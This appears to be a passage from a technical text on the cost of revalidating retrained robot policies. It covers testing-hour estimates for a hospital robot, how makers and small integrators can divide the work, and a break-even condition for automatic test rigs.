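The hospital robot gives a rough idea of how much testing time revalidation takes. Suppose a retrained version needs 600 restocking trials at four minutes each, 200 collision tests at three minutes and 100 tests with deliberate faults at six minutes. These tests would take 60 robot-hours and detect only fairly large losses of skill. The new hand might add another 30 hours for grip, pinch and stopping tests, plus a new hazard analysis. A maker that ships three bodies has to repeat most of this work for each one.

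Sixty hours of testing a month comes to about seven minutes per robot for a maker with 500 identical robots, but ten hours per robot for a small integrator with six, which would also have to pay someone to run the tests. Most small firms would skip the tests or stop taking updates.

The maker and the integrator can divide the work. The maker can test the policy, monitor and fallback on each standard body and send the integrator the results, along with what each result depends on. The integrator then repeats only the tests that depend on the site, such as those for stopping distance on the site's floor, reach around its shelves and any tool the integrator has added. This works only if the maker hands over real evidence. Small customers can also take one update a quarter instead of one a month, as long as urgent safety fixes arrive separately.

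Frequent updates justify investment in automatic testing. Luo and colleagues give a simple condition for when such equipment pays for itself:

$$\sum_i (s_i - m_i) > C_0$$

Here $C_0$ is the effort needed to set it up, $s_i$ is the effort it saves on use $i$ and $m_i$ is the upkeep, all in the same unit. If an automatic test rig takes 400 staff-hours to build, saves 45 hours per update and needs five hours of upkeep each time, it breaks even after ten updates. If a new hand makes the rig useless after six updates, the maker has lost 160 hours. A maker that changes its hardware often should therefore prefer simple tests that it can adapt.

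Whether an update justifies its checks also depends on how much it saves while in use. In the permissions experiments, when each new program handled only one batch of work, checking cost more than the improvement saved. At 100 batches per program, the total cost including checks was about 63% to 65% of the original program's. Similarly, 60 hours of robot tests can be worthwhile for a version that stays in service for a year, but probably not for one replaced after a week.
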